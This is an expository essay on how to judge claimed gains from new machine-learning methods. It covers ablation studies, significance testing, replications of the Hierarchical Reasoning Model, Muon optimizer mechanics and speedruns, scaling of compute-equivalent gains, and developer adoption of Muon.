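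This explanation doesn't account for all 16 points. LAMBADA is one of 12 tests, so losing 42 points on it lowers the average by only 3.5. According to the paper, each of the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points, which lowers the average by at most another 7.3. The total is at most about 11, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The account of SSMax has the same problem. It describes losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test and no large drop on any, which can't average 6.2. Both methods clearly did badly, but the paper's account of which abilities they lost may be unreliable.

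The wider lesson about loss is sound, though it has limits. Attention residuals and SSMax had almost the same accuracy, but loss was 13% above the baseline for attention residuals and only 3% above it for SSMax. Loss was a fair indication of the problem with attention residuals but badly understated the problems with the other two methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers who change how attention weights words should always test what the model can do.

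### What nineteen tests can establish

Anyone who tests enough useless methods will eventually find one that appears to work. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. A test of a useless method therefore has a 95% chance of giving no significant result. With 19 independent tests of useless methods, the chance of getting no significant results is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore about 62%. These 19 tests share a baseline and so aren't fully independent, but the risk is still large.

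The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a result is significant at the 0.05 level only if its uncorrected p-value is no higher than 0.05 ÷ 19, or about 0.0026. Zhao and colleagues report corrected p-values of 0.00015 for Softpick and 0.027 for HybridNorm, and none below 0.05 for the other four improvements.

Those two numbers are less certain than they look. The team calculated them by dividing each gain by the baseline's standard deviation of 0.21 points, treating that figure as exact even though it comes from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, three runs with this spread are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 points.

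Student's t-test allows for this uncertainty. Comparing the single HybridNorm run with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of about 0.11, which isn't significant even before the correction. The first Softpick run gives about 0.06. The full evidence for Softpick is stronger, because the team trained it three times and its lowest score (49.05%) was above the baseline's highest (48.53%). The team's own t-test on those six runs gives p = 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is about 0.10, so even the best result in the study misses the 5% threshold.

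The team also measured the spread for QK-Norm, and both QK-Norm and Softpick had smaller spreads than the baseline. If every method has the same true spread, all nine runs can be used to estimate it, and Softpick's corrected p-value drops to about 0.01. HybridNorm's would still be about 0.25. So Softpick probably does help a little at this size, but that conclusion assumes equal spreads, which three runs per method can't test.

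The paper also checks Softpick by combining the results of the 12 separate tests into a p-value of 0.0044. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but all of them were run on the same few trained models, and a model that happens to turn out well may do better on many tests at once. When results move together in this way, the calculation counts the same luck several times and overstates the evidence, although the paper describes the method as conservative in such cases.

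It is also unclear whether the noise floor includes the effect of data order. The paper's main text says each seed changed both the model's starting values and the order of the training data, but an appendix says the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the true spread between training runs could be larger than 0.21 points.

Losses of 6 or 16 points are far too large for noise to plausibly explain. But noise does make it harder to say that the seven modifications in the middle do nothing, since a real gain of 0.3 points would look the same as no gain. The study supports the conclusions that none of the 19 modifications produced a large improvement under these conditions, and that a claimed gain of half a point from one run at this size deserves little confidence.

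### Replicating a score and replicating its cause

Ablations can also test the inventors' explanation for a single system's success. They did not support the explanation for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score, although the score itself held up fairly well.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network of only 27 million parameters that scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% in the same comparison. The network had trained on only about 1,000 puzzles and no general text. Its inventors, most of them at Sapient Intelligence in Singapore, credited a design inspired by the brain. A slow module plans, and a fast module takes several detailed steps for each step of the slow one. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network so that it can improve its answer over several passes. During training, the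 network gets a correction after every pass.

The system scored 32% when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on 100 hidden puzzles. The foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the drop from the public puzzles "on the high side of normal variation" and treats the claim as approximately reproduced. The foundation hadn't matched the two sets for difficulty, and the 32% score has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

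To find the cause, the foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. Without any tuning, the replacement came within about 5 points of the original, and the original's extra computation may explain some of that gap. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra passes during training. When answering in a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

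Another experiment cast doubt on how general the reasoning was. The original system trained on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles and on 560 other puzzles. This was legitimate because the system never saw the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from learning those particular test puzzles. The network also relies on an identification number for each puzzle and can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

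A few months after the original paper, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed much of the design and got better results. Its Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network instead of two modules, and the design isn't justified by comparison with the brain. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 40.3% for the original. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for the original. Adding a second network back lowered that to 82.4%, which is further evidence against the idea that the gain came from having two modules.

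But her work also shows that the repeated steps inside each pass can be useful, even though ARC Prize's ablation found that they added little to the original system. That system sent its training corrections through only the last two of the six steps in each pass. Its inventors justified this shortcut by assuming that the network's internal state had settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that it had, and a later analysis, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), also found that the assumption fails. When she sent the corrections through a whole cycle of steps, her model's Sudoku score rose from 56.5% to 87.4%.

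So the inner steps could contribute a lot once the training used them properly. As in the ResNet experiment, a component's contribution depended on the rest of the system. But the improvement was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1 than on Sudoku, and the detailed ablations were all on Sudoku, so it isn't clear how far the finding extends.

The newer model's score needs the same scrutiny. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the version ARC Prize had verified. Voting among 1,000 answers to altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points over a single answer, and replacing the puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The small network therefore explains only part of the score.

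Researchers have nonetheless kept building on the idea. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a growing family of models that repeatedly refine an internal state, with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model among the earliest. The original model's two-speed hierarchy has proved less useful than the repetition. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that, even for the simplified model, researchers disagree about why it helps to store the current answer separately from the working state. The paper describes a rival design that replaces the stored answer with a shortcut to earlier information.

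### Methods that need their own settings

The main objection to controlled comparisons is that identical settings can be unfair. A learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, may suit one design and ruin another. LayerScale starts each layer's contribution at one ten-thousandth of its normal strength. Its inventors reported gains using different settings, chosen to suit it. In the 2026 study it lost 0.9 points, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that its layers may have learned too slowly to catch up. They also accept that different settings might have prevented HybridNorm from breaking down.

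Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed anyway, because tuning each method separately would restore the confound they were trying to remove. If a new method gets 20 attempts at finding good settings and the baseline gets one, nobody can tell whether the method or the search produced the gain. They also argued that a really useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few of their many methods should have suited the shared settings by chance.

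The team also tried tuning one of the methods that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the shared settings, its loss partway through training was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. Of 25 other configurations, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer. Those two also cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes much of what makes the method distinctive.

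This is useful evidence about one method, but it doesn't show that tuning would have failed to rescue the others. The reply about luck is also weaker than it looks, because the shared settings favor the baseline. Researchers have spent years finding settings that work for the ordinary Transformer. Tuning each method separately brings back the confound only when one side gets more tuning. A fairer test would give the baseline and every new method the same number of tuning attempts.

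Testing several configurations of each design takes a lot of machine time. Each of the smaller models in the 2026 study took about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips, so 20 runs took about 13 days. Ten configurations for each design would take more than four months, before any repeats with new seeds. A shared recipe is a reasonable compromise. It shows whether developers can add a method to their existing system without adjusting everything else, which is what many of them want to know, but it doesn't show how good the method could be at its best.

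### How to read a failed replication

A method can fail a controlled test because it doesn't work, or because the testers built it differently, chose settings that didn't suit it, or tried it at the wrong size or on the wrong tasks. The first step is to check what they built, since a poor result for a simplified version is weak evidence against the complete method. Zhao and colleagues disclose where they departed from the published methods. Their Selective Attention works within each layer instead of accumulating information across layers, and their version of hyper-connections omits part of the original design because their shared code couldn't support it.

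It also helps to know whether the testers could reproduce the original result. If a team repeats the inventors' experiment and sees the gain, then loses it on its own data and settings, it has learned that the method works under some conditions. It can then change those conditions one at a time to find out which matter. A team that never sees the gain can't tell whether the method is fragile or its own code is wrong. Neither of these large studies repeated the original experiment for each method, which would have multiplied the work. The 2026 team did retrain its baseline on a different brand of chip, and the average was within 0.01 points of the first run. That is good evidence that the baseline was working properly, but little evidence about the modifications.

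A method that fails on one kind of task may still work on another. The Universal Transformer did badly on language tasks in 2021, even after tuning. In 2025, ARC Prize noted that the outer loop of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model closely resembles the Universal Transformer, since both use repeated refinement and a learned rule for when to stop. That loop was the most valuable part of the system on small sets of visual puzzles.

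But a careful failed replication should change what people expect. Developers can no longer use the inventors' reported gain to predict what the method will add to a different system, and anyone who still believes in the method should be able to name the condition the test lacked. For HybridNorm, that would be a set of training settings under which the 3-billion-parameter model finishes training and still beats the baseline.

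## The view that a gain must hold against tuned baselines and at larger scale

The two large Transformer studies gave every method the same settings, which probably favoured the established design. Papers that announce a new method usually have the opposite bias, because the inventors tune their own method and often take the baseline's settings from older work. A gain can also disappear in a larger model, as HybridNorm's did.

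Research on optimizers has run into both problems. At each training step, software calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, averages each parameter's recent gradients, divides the average by their typical size, and shrinks every parameter slightly (weight decay). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimizers whose inventors claimed faster training than AdamW, eight of them by a factor of two, though most developers had kept using AdamW.

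Keller Jordan, who co-invented Muon, one of the ten, said in 2025 that he had not written a proper paper on it because he saw no relationship between publishing good-looking results about an optimizer and having one that works. "I only trust speedruns," he added. A speedrun is an open contest to train a model to a fixed standard faster than the current record. Someone writing a paper has little to gain from improving the baseline, but in a contest, retuning the record holder's method can be the easiest way to win.

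Other researchers put more weight on scale. They measure a gain on models of several sizes and check whether it shrinks, holds or grows as computation increases.

### How Muon works

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once, and each training step has three parts:

1. Momentum: add the new gradient matrix G to a slightly reduced copy of the running total, M ← μM + G. The default μ is 0.95.
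2. Orthogonalisation: replace M with a matrix O that contains the same patterns at nearly equal strength.
3. Update: change the weights, W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

The second part is what distinguishes Muon. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength that mathematicians call a singular value. If a few strong patterns dominate M, an update that used M directly would barely move the weights along the weaker ones. Exact orthogonalisation sets every strength to 1, but it is slow. Muon approximates it with a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times:

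X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

The formula leaves the patterns alone and turns each strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Here is what happens to three different strengths:

| Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

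The strongest of these patterns starts out 50 times as strong as the weakest and ends up only 1.1 times as strong. None of the strengths settles at exactly 1, but they only need to be similar for this purpose.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, claim that the method learns over 30% more from the same data and adds less than 3% to training time. They recommend it only for the matrices inside the network. In a model described as "trained with Muon", AdamW still trains the layers that convert words to numbers and back, and any parameters that don't form a matrix.

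An ablation supports the inventors' explanation of why Muon works. In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) started with AdamW on a 350-million-parameter model and got a perplexity of 17.78. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.) Removing the division by gradient size raised perplexity to 70.74. Adding orthogonalisation in its place lowered it to 16.86, and Muon's smaller refinements lowered it to 16.60, so orthogonalisation accounts for most of the improvement over AdamW.

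### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the original NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached that loss when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model. Entrants can change the network as well as the training procedure. The fixed target makes the results easy to interpret, because the gain is the time saved.

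Karpathy's version took 45 minutes on this hardware in May 2024. *Muon* (2024), another version of the inventors' project page, reports that the optimizer improved the record by a factor of 1.35. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. Muon was only one of more than a dozen changes that entrants had combined by summer 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). In June 2026 Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7.

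That is about 35 times as fast as the starting point, a gain equal to about 12 improvements the size of Muon's. The overall record is therefore weak evidence about any one component. The 1.35 figure for Muon is better evidence, though it comes from Muon's inventors, whose leader also runs the contest. But the code is public, so anyone who thought AdamW was badly tuned could have retuned it and taken the record back, and later entrants mostly refined Muon instead.

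Measuring training time also rewards faster software, which has nothing to do with how well an optimizer learns. A newer track of the contest counts training steps instead and has no time limit. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the network and data are fixed, and entrants can change only the optimizer, the starting values, the learning-rate schedule and a few other settings.

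Entries also have to pass a statistical test, because otherwise someone could rerun a slightly slow method until a lucky seed reached the target. Entrants therefore submit evidence from repeated runs. Prime Intellect describes one candidate record supported by 31 runs and another supported by 8.

Results on the track soon showed how much an existing method can still improve. *Leaderboard* (2026), a log from one group working on the problem, lists two starting results for Muon dated 26 April 2026. Muon needed 3,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.02, and 3,500 with a rate of 0.025 and slightly stronger weight decay. In May, Backlist carried Jordan's announcement that he had borrowed settings from rivals entering variants of Muon. He raised the learning rate to 0.035 and measured the final loss 25 steps before the planned end of training. This retuning cut plain Muon's step count from 3,325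 to 3,250.

A new optimizer that needed 3,300 steps would have beaten Muon before that change and lost to it afterwards, even though neither algorithm had changed. Between the first entry and the May result, Muon became 1.11 times as efficient by this measure, and many claimed improvements in optimizers are no larger than that. Any comparison with a tuned baseline therefore needs to include the baseline's date, because one that was well tuned in April was out of date by the end of May.

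### What a small contest selects for

Prime Intellect ran two AI coding agents on the step-counting track for about two weeks. Over roughly 10,000 training runs, the agents cut the count to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. They did this by combining and tuning published ideas. In one phase the team accepted only new ideas, and none of them improved on the baseline. Removing components also helped, in one case saving about 20 steps, because some of the additions had made the result worse.

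The agents sometimes undertuned the new method, whereas the usual mistake is to undertune the baseline. They tried an unfamiliar optimizer without first adjusting its learning rate, then gave up on it. Prime Intellect suspects that they rejected some good ideas this way. Everyone in a contest has a reason to tune the leading method, but they may try a new one only once and quickly.

Critics of speedruns worry more that a contest on a small model rewards tricks that only work on small models. Some evidence supports this. The agents' best entry used a learning-rate schedule planned for 3,050 steps and reached the target well before the schedule ended, which is useful when the only goal is to reach the target as early as possible. Weight decay is a clearer example. Entrants in the original speedrun left out the ordinary form because they found it did more harm than good, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese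 developer, found that without it some weights in its larger models grew too large over long training runs.

Jordan's group reported that Muon's advantage continued in models of 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but the contest itself gives good evidence only that a method works near the contest's own model size and target loss. A developer needs a different experiment to find out whether the gain holds beyond that.

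### Tuning every optimizer equally

Wen and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on AdamW and ten other optimizers, including Muon, using models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb called the Chinchilla ratio, and also with two, four and eight times as much data.

The team tuned the optimizers in three phases. In the first, it varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, across a range of values and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. It cycled through the settings until no change helped that much, and did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and data. In the second phase, it tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale, in six more combinations. In the third, it fitted a formula to the best values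 and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, the team ran the full search for AdamW at that size and found settings that lowered the loss by less than 0.003 compared with the formula's.

The team then worked out how much data AdamW would need to match each rival optimizer's loss. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to reach the same loss as a rival did with 10 billion, the rival's speed-up is 1.4.

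The baseline was a large part of the problem. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Raising it alone made AdamW train a model of about 100 million parameters almost twice as fast. A paper that compared a new optimizer with AdamW under the old recipe could report a nearly twofold speed-up even if the new optimizer was no better than tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

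Tuning the baseline's learning rate did not always make a comparison fair. Sophia's inventors had done it, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage in models under half a billion parameters. Giving every optimizer AdamW's settings would also have been unfair, because AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1, whereas Lion needed about 0.6.

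No optimizer in the study reached a speed-up of 2. The most successful, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix. Their speed-up fell from as much as about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, a simple 2016 variant of AdamW that adds a form of look-ahead called Nesterov momentum did about as well as Muon. The average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning were 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon, so Muon's lower loss didn't visibly improve what the model could do.

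These speed-ups are measured in training data, but Muon takes longer to process each batch. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got the extra time per step below 10%. An extra 10% would cancel a 1.1-times speed-up, and even the 3% that Muon's inventors claim would reduce the time saved from about 9% to about 6%. *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), which presents a faster way to do the orthogonalisation, warns that the overhead grows rapidly with model size. A developer would have to measure the time on its own hardware.

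The results also don't settle what happens in larger models. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If the measured speed-up kept falling at the rate it fell from 1.4 to 1.1, the advantage would be gone by about 3 billion parameters. But *AdamW or Muon?*, a blog post, compared the two at 4.7 billion parameters, trying five learning rates for each, and Muon still came out slightly ahead, with a loss of 2.237 against 2.243. Such a small gap between the single best run of each is weak evidence that Muon helps at that size, but somewhat better evidence that it hadn't become a clear disadvantage. Some developers have since used Muon in far larger models.

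The ranking of two optimizers can change when developers lower the learning rate, as they usually do towards the end of training. Wen and colleagues therefore advise comparing only finished runs. One of Prime Intellect's agents repeatedly stopped runs early, so it may have discarded methods that would have caught up.

### Other kinds of model and longer texts

A trial and a real product differ in more than model size. Li and colleagues tested 24 optimizers on models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using passages of 256 tokens. They then tested 12 of the stronger ones with better training data, passages of about 32,000 tokens and four network designs.

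APOLLO, which saves memory by storing a compressed summary of past gradients, came first in the short-passage test at 1 billion parameters but last or nearly last in every long-passage test. To find out why, the team reused the original data and network and varied the passage length. The table gives the perplexities.

| Optimizer | 256-token passages | 32,000-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 13.53 | 35.40 |
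| Muon | 13.72 | 22.54 |
| SOAP | 14.04 | 21.62 |
| AdamW | 14.48 | 21.87 |
| Lion | 17.02 | 23.31 |

Li and colleagues think that long passages produce more complicated gradients, so the compressed summary loses too much, but they didn't measure this directly. The total amount of training also differed between the two columns, so we can't tell from the table how much of each increase came from passage length. Still, APOLLO's perplexity rose by 21.9 and AdamW's by only 7.4, a gap that is hard to explain by a difference that affected every optimizer alike.

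Muon also fell behind AdamW on long passages. It had lower perplexity than AdamW in four of the eight combinations of network design and size, one of them by only 0.01. It did best on gated linear attention and lost to AdamW on the ordinary Transformer at both sizes. SOAP came first in seven of the eight combinations, but its calculations took about 1,370 milliseconds per step at 1 billion parameters, compared with 19 for AdamW, and it needed almost six times as much memory.

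Researchers can tune many settings carefully and still handicap the baseline through one they hold fixed. This may also have contributed to the change in Muon's ranking. Li and colleagues turned off weight decay in the first stage to isolate the rest of each optimizer. This reduced AdamW to Adam, an older method, and Wen and colleagues had found weight decay essential for getting the best from every optimizer they tested. So AdamW was probably a weaker baseline in the first stage than in the second, which may partly explain the early lead of Muon and APOLLO.

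Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers. Muon beat AdamW by 5.2 percentage points on a small vision Transformer. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Muon scored slightly lower than AdamW (75.25% against 75.56%), although the paper's text describes this result as a modest gain. An optimizer's advantage evidently depends on the network it trains, so a result on one design doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

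### How a gain can depend on scale

To compare gains across sizes, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 300 units of computation to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3. The gain may depend on the amount of computation at which the methods are compared, though people often quote a single number for a method.

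The reason is how loss falls as training runs get larger. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, often falls roughly as a power of the computation C. Suppose the reducible loss is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how fast it falls.

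Say the old method uses computation C, and the new one reaches the same loss with C′. Then

a·C^(−α) = b·C′^(−β), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) at every scale. A small drop in loss can then give a large gain. With α = 0.05, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 5% has a gain of (1/0.95)^20, or about 2.8.

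The gain grows with computation if the new method has the larger exponent. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.05, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so a thousand times more computation makes it about four times larger. If the new method has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, where the old method is better. A smaller exponent could explain Muon's declining advantage, though four model sizes are too few to establish an exponent.

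A speedrun has a fixed target loss, so it measures the gain at a single point on these curves. Two methods can have the same gain at that point even if, just past it, one becomes much more valuable and the other becomes useless.

### LSTMs and Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does seem to grow with scale. Many researchers used LSTMs for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The team tuned the learning rate for both designs. For the LSTM, they also used one layer, which did better than two, and removed dropout, which had been making the results worse.

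The models were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The team subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, then compared how much computation each design needed to reach the same reducible loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

Those two ratios show how quickly the gap widens. If both curves follow power laws, another fall in reducible loss of the same proportion, to about 1.8, would raise the ratio to about 106. Extended the other way, the curves meet at a reducible loss of about 5.5, so a contest with a target that easy would not have revealed the Transformer's advantage.

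The team found nothing similar for the improvements made to the Transformer after 2017. It built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four of them, including the newer normalisation and way of marking word positions. The modern version was better, but the two had nearly the same scaling exponent, so its advantage stayed about the same across the sizes tested. Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent was also roughly constant.

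Scale also matters when estimating the pace of progress. Other researchers had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 models. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose value grows with computation: the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

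If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of new methods may be one old method becoming more effective as computing budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. A method whose gain is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.2 would then appear to improve by about 33% a year, even if nobody changed it. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline, so the same years might show rapid progress when compared with LSTMs but hardly any when compared with the first Transformers.

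### Curves that bend

The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller, so small errors in an exponent become large. Suppose the gain is proportional to C^0.2, where C is computation, but a study can only place the exponent between 0.15 and 0.25. With a million times more computation, the gain would grow by a factor of about 16, but the study's estimate would be anywhere from 8 to 32. Even that range assumes that the curve keeps its shape. The fitted exponents also depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly.

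In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. Later researchers found that the exponents in their rule were wrong, partly because the experiments were too small and didn't count some of the parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study from DeepMind recommended increasing model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules do about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, so a check at that scale would not have revealed the error. The difference appears only in larger models, and it reaches a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

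Some evidence supports Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. It implies a gain of about 77 from Transformers at the scale of 2017 models, and two earlier estimates for roughly that period were 60 and 20 to 50. The agreement is loose, but it makes it look unlikely that the gain stayed at 7.9. Less evidence supports the figure of several hundred for 2023. Few people still train large LSTMs, so a direct test would mean spending a lot of money on a method that researchers expect to perform worse.

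This difficulty limits how far anyone can apply the standard. Tests at several sizes can show whether a gain is shrinking, so a developer can drop a fading method before paying for a large run. They are less able to show that a gain will last up to the largest scale, which requires training the large model.

### Whether a constant 10% counts

Even if more tests show Muon saving a steady 10% of computation at every size, some people would hesitate to call this a lasting shift, because it doesn't let anyone build something they couldn't build before. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a 10% saving is worth about 27 days of growth, while the 29-fold gap between LSTMs and Transformers is worth almost two and a half years.

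A 10% saving is still worth having for a developer. It would save $10 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and the saving would repeat with each new model. Such a method could last for many years by the standard of continued use, but a forecaster could reasonably leave it out of the trend.

Small gains can also accumulate, but to less than their product. Ten gains of 1.1 times each would multiply to 2.6 times. Gundlach and colleagues measured the separate gains from the changes that lead from their LSTM to a modern Transformer. These gains multiply to 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times, presumably because some of them fix the same weakness. A developer who already uses several good methods should therefore expect less than the reported 10% from the next one, and has to measure the gain against their current system.

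## The view that adoption by developers decides the matter

A developer planning a real training run can't rely on other people's measurements alone, so it usually tests a new method on its own system before deciding whether to use it. People who judge by adoption treat that decision as the best evidence outsiders are likely to get. The developer has probably run experiments that it will never publish, and it loses money if it chooses badly. Wen and colleagues put pretraining at over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, and a method that fails partway through pretraining can waste much of that money.

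Adoption also tests methods at sizes that controlled studies don't reach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of models from the same company, describes using Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of about six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest run in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, which took about 1.4 × 10²¹.

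But that run almost certainly had no control, because training a second model of that size just to check the optimizer would be far too expensive. The report credits Muon with faster convergence and greater stability, but its section on the optimizer gives no figures for either. A successful run is strong evidence that a method works at that size, but much weaker evidence that the old method would have done worse.

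People seem to act on this view more than they defend it outright. PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, the page where programmers can download Muon's code, lists the method's use by the developer of the Kimi models under "Accomplishments", alongside its speed records. People also treat a developer's rejection of a method as evidence against it. In October 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax explained why it had gone back to an older kind of attention. Scholak, who was working on models with the newer kind, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that the first instinct on hearing such news is "to listen (and cry)".

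### What to count

Observers can measure a method's spread in at least five ways. Each needs a denominator, because a list of adopters doesn't show how many developers had the chance to adopt the method.

| Measure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Time from publication to first large-scale use by another group | Other methods from the same period, including those nobody took up |
| Share of new models that report the method | New models above a stated size whose developers disclose that part of the training |
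| Number of tasks and model types | All those on which somebody has tried the method, including failures |
| Retention in the developer's next generation | Adopters that have since trained a new model from scratch |
| Status as a default in common software | The main training packages, counting an optional feature separately from a default |

A method's measured share of adoption can depend heavily on which models are counted. Suppose developers release 20 large models in a year, eight of the technical reports name the optimizer, and four of those name Muon. Muon's share is 50% among the models with a known optimizer, but across all 20 it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Counting models also gives extra weight to companies that release often, so it helps to count companies as well.

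The average delay before adoption is misleading if it leaves out methods that haven't been adopted. Of the ten newer optimizers on Wen and colleagues' list, Muon was the only one for which they could name a notable adopter in September 2025. An average based on Muon alone would make adoption look quick, even though some of the others will probably never be adopted.

The observer also needs to define "large-scale", preferably before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a threshold that a favoured method has just passed.

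### Muon's record since 2024

Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, adopted Muon early. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, February 2025) appeared within about five months of Muon's publication. It reported that to work well in larger models, Muon needed weight decay and an adjustment to how far each update moves the parameters. With those changes, the team trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and released their software.

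That September, Wen and colleagues still wrote that developers had not taken up the new optimizers, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the "notable exception". They cited reports on DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models as examples of this lack of adoption. Nine months later, the DeepSeek-V4 report showed that DeepSeek had switched.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further step called head-wise Muon. Attention runs as several parallel "heads", and head-wise Muon orthogonalises each head's parameters separately instead of treating them as one matrix. DeepSeek found that this worked better and cites the reports on two other models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as confirmation. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability.

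| Date | Model | Developer | Reported use of Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Moonlight | Moonshot | Trained on 5.7 trillion tokens |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | A variant called MuonClip |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Head-wise version, according to DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Most of the network |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Head-wise version, according to DeepSeek |
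| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Most weight matrices, with the head-wise version for part of attention |

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls Muon "increasingly used", and the table supports that. But the table doesn't show Muon's share of new models, because it leaves out the large models that developers trained without Muon.

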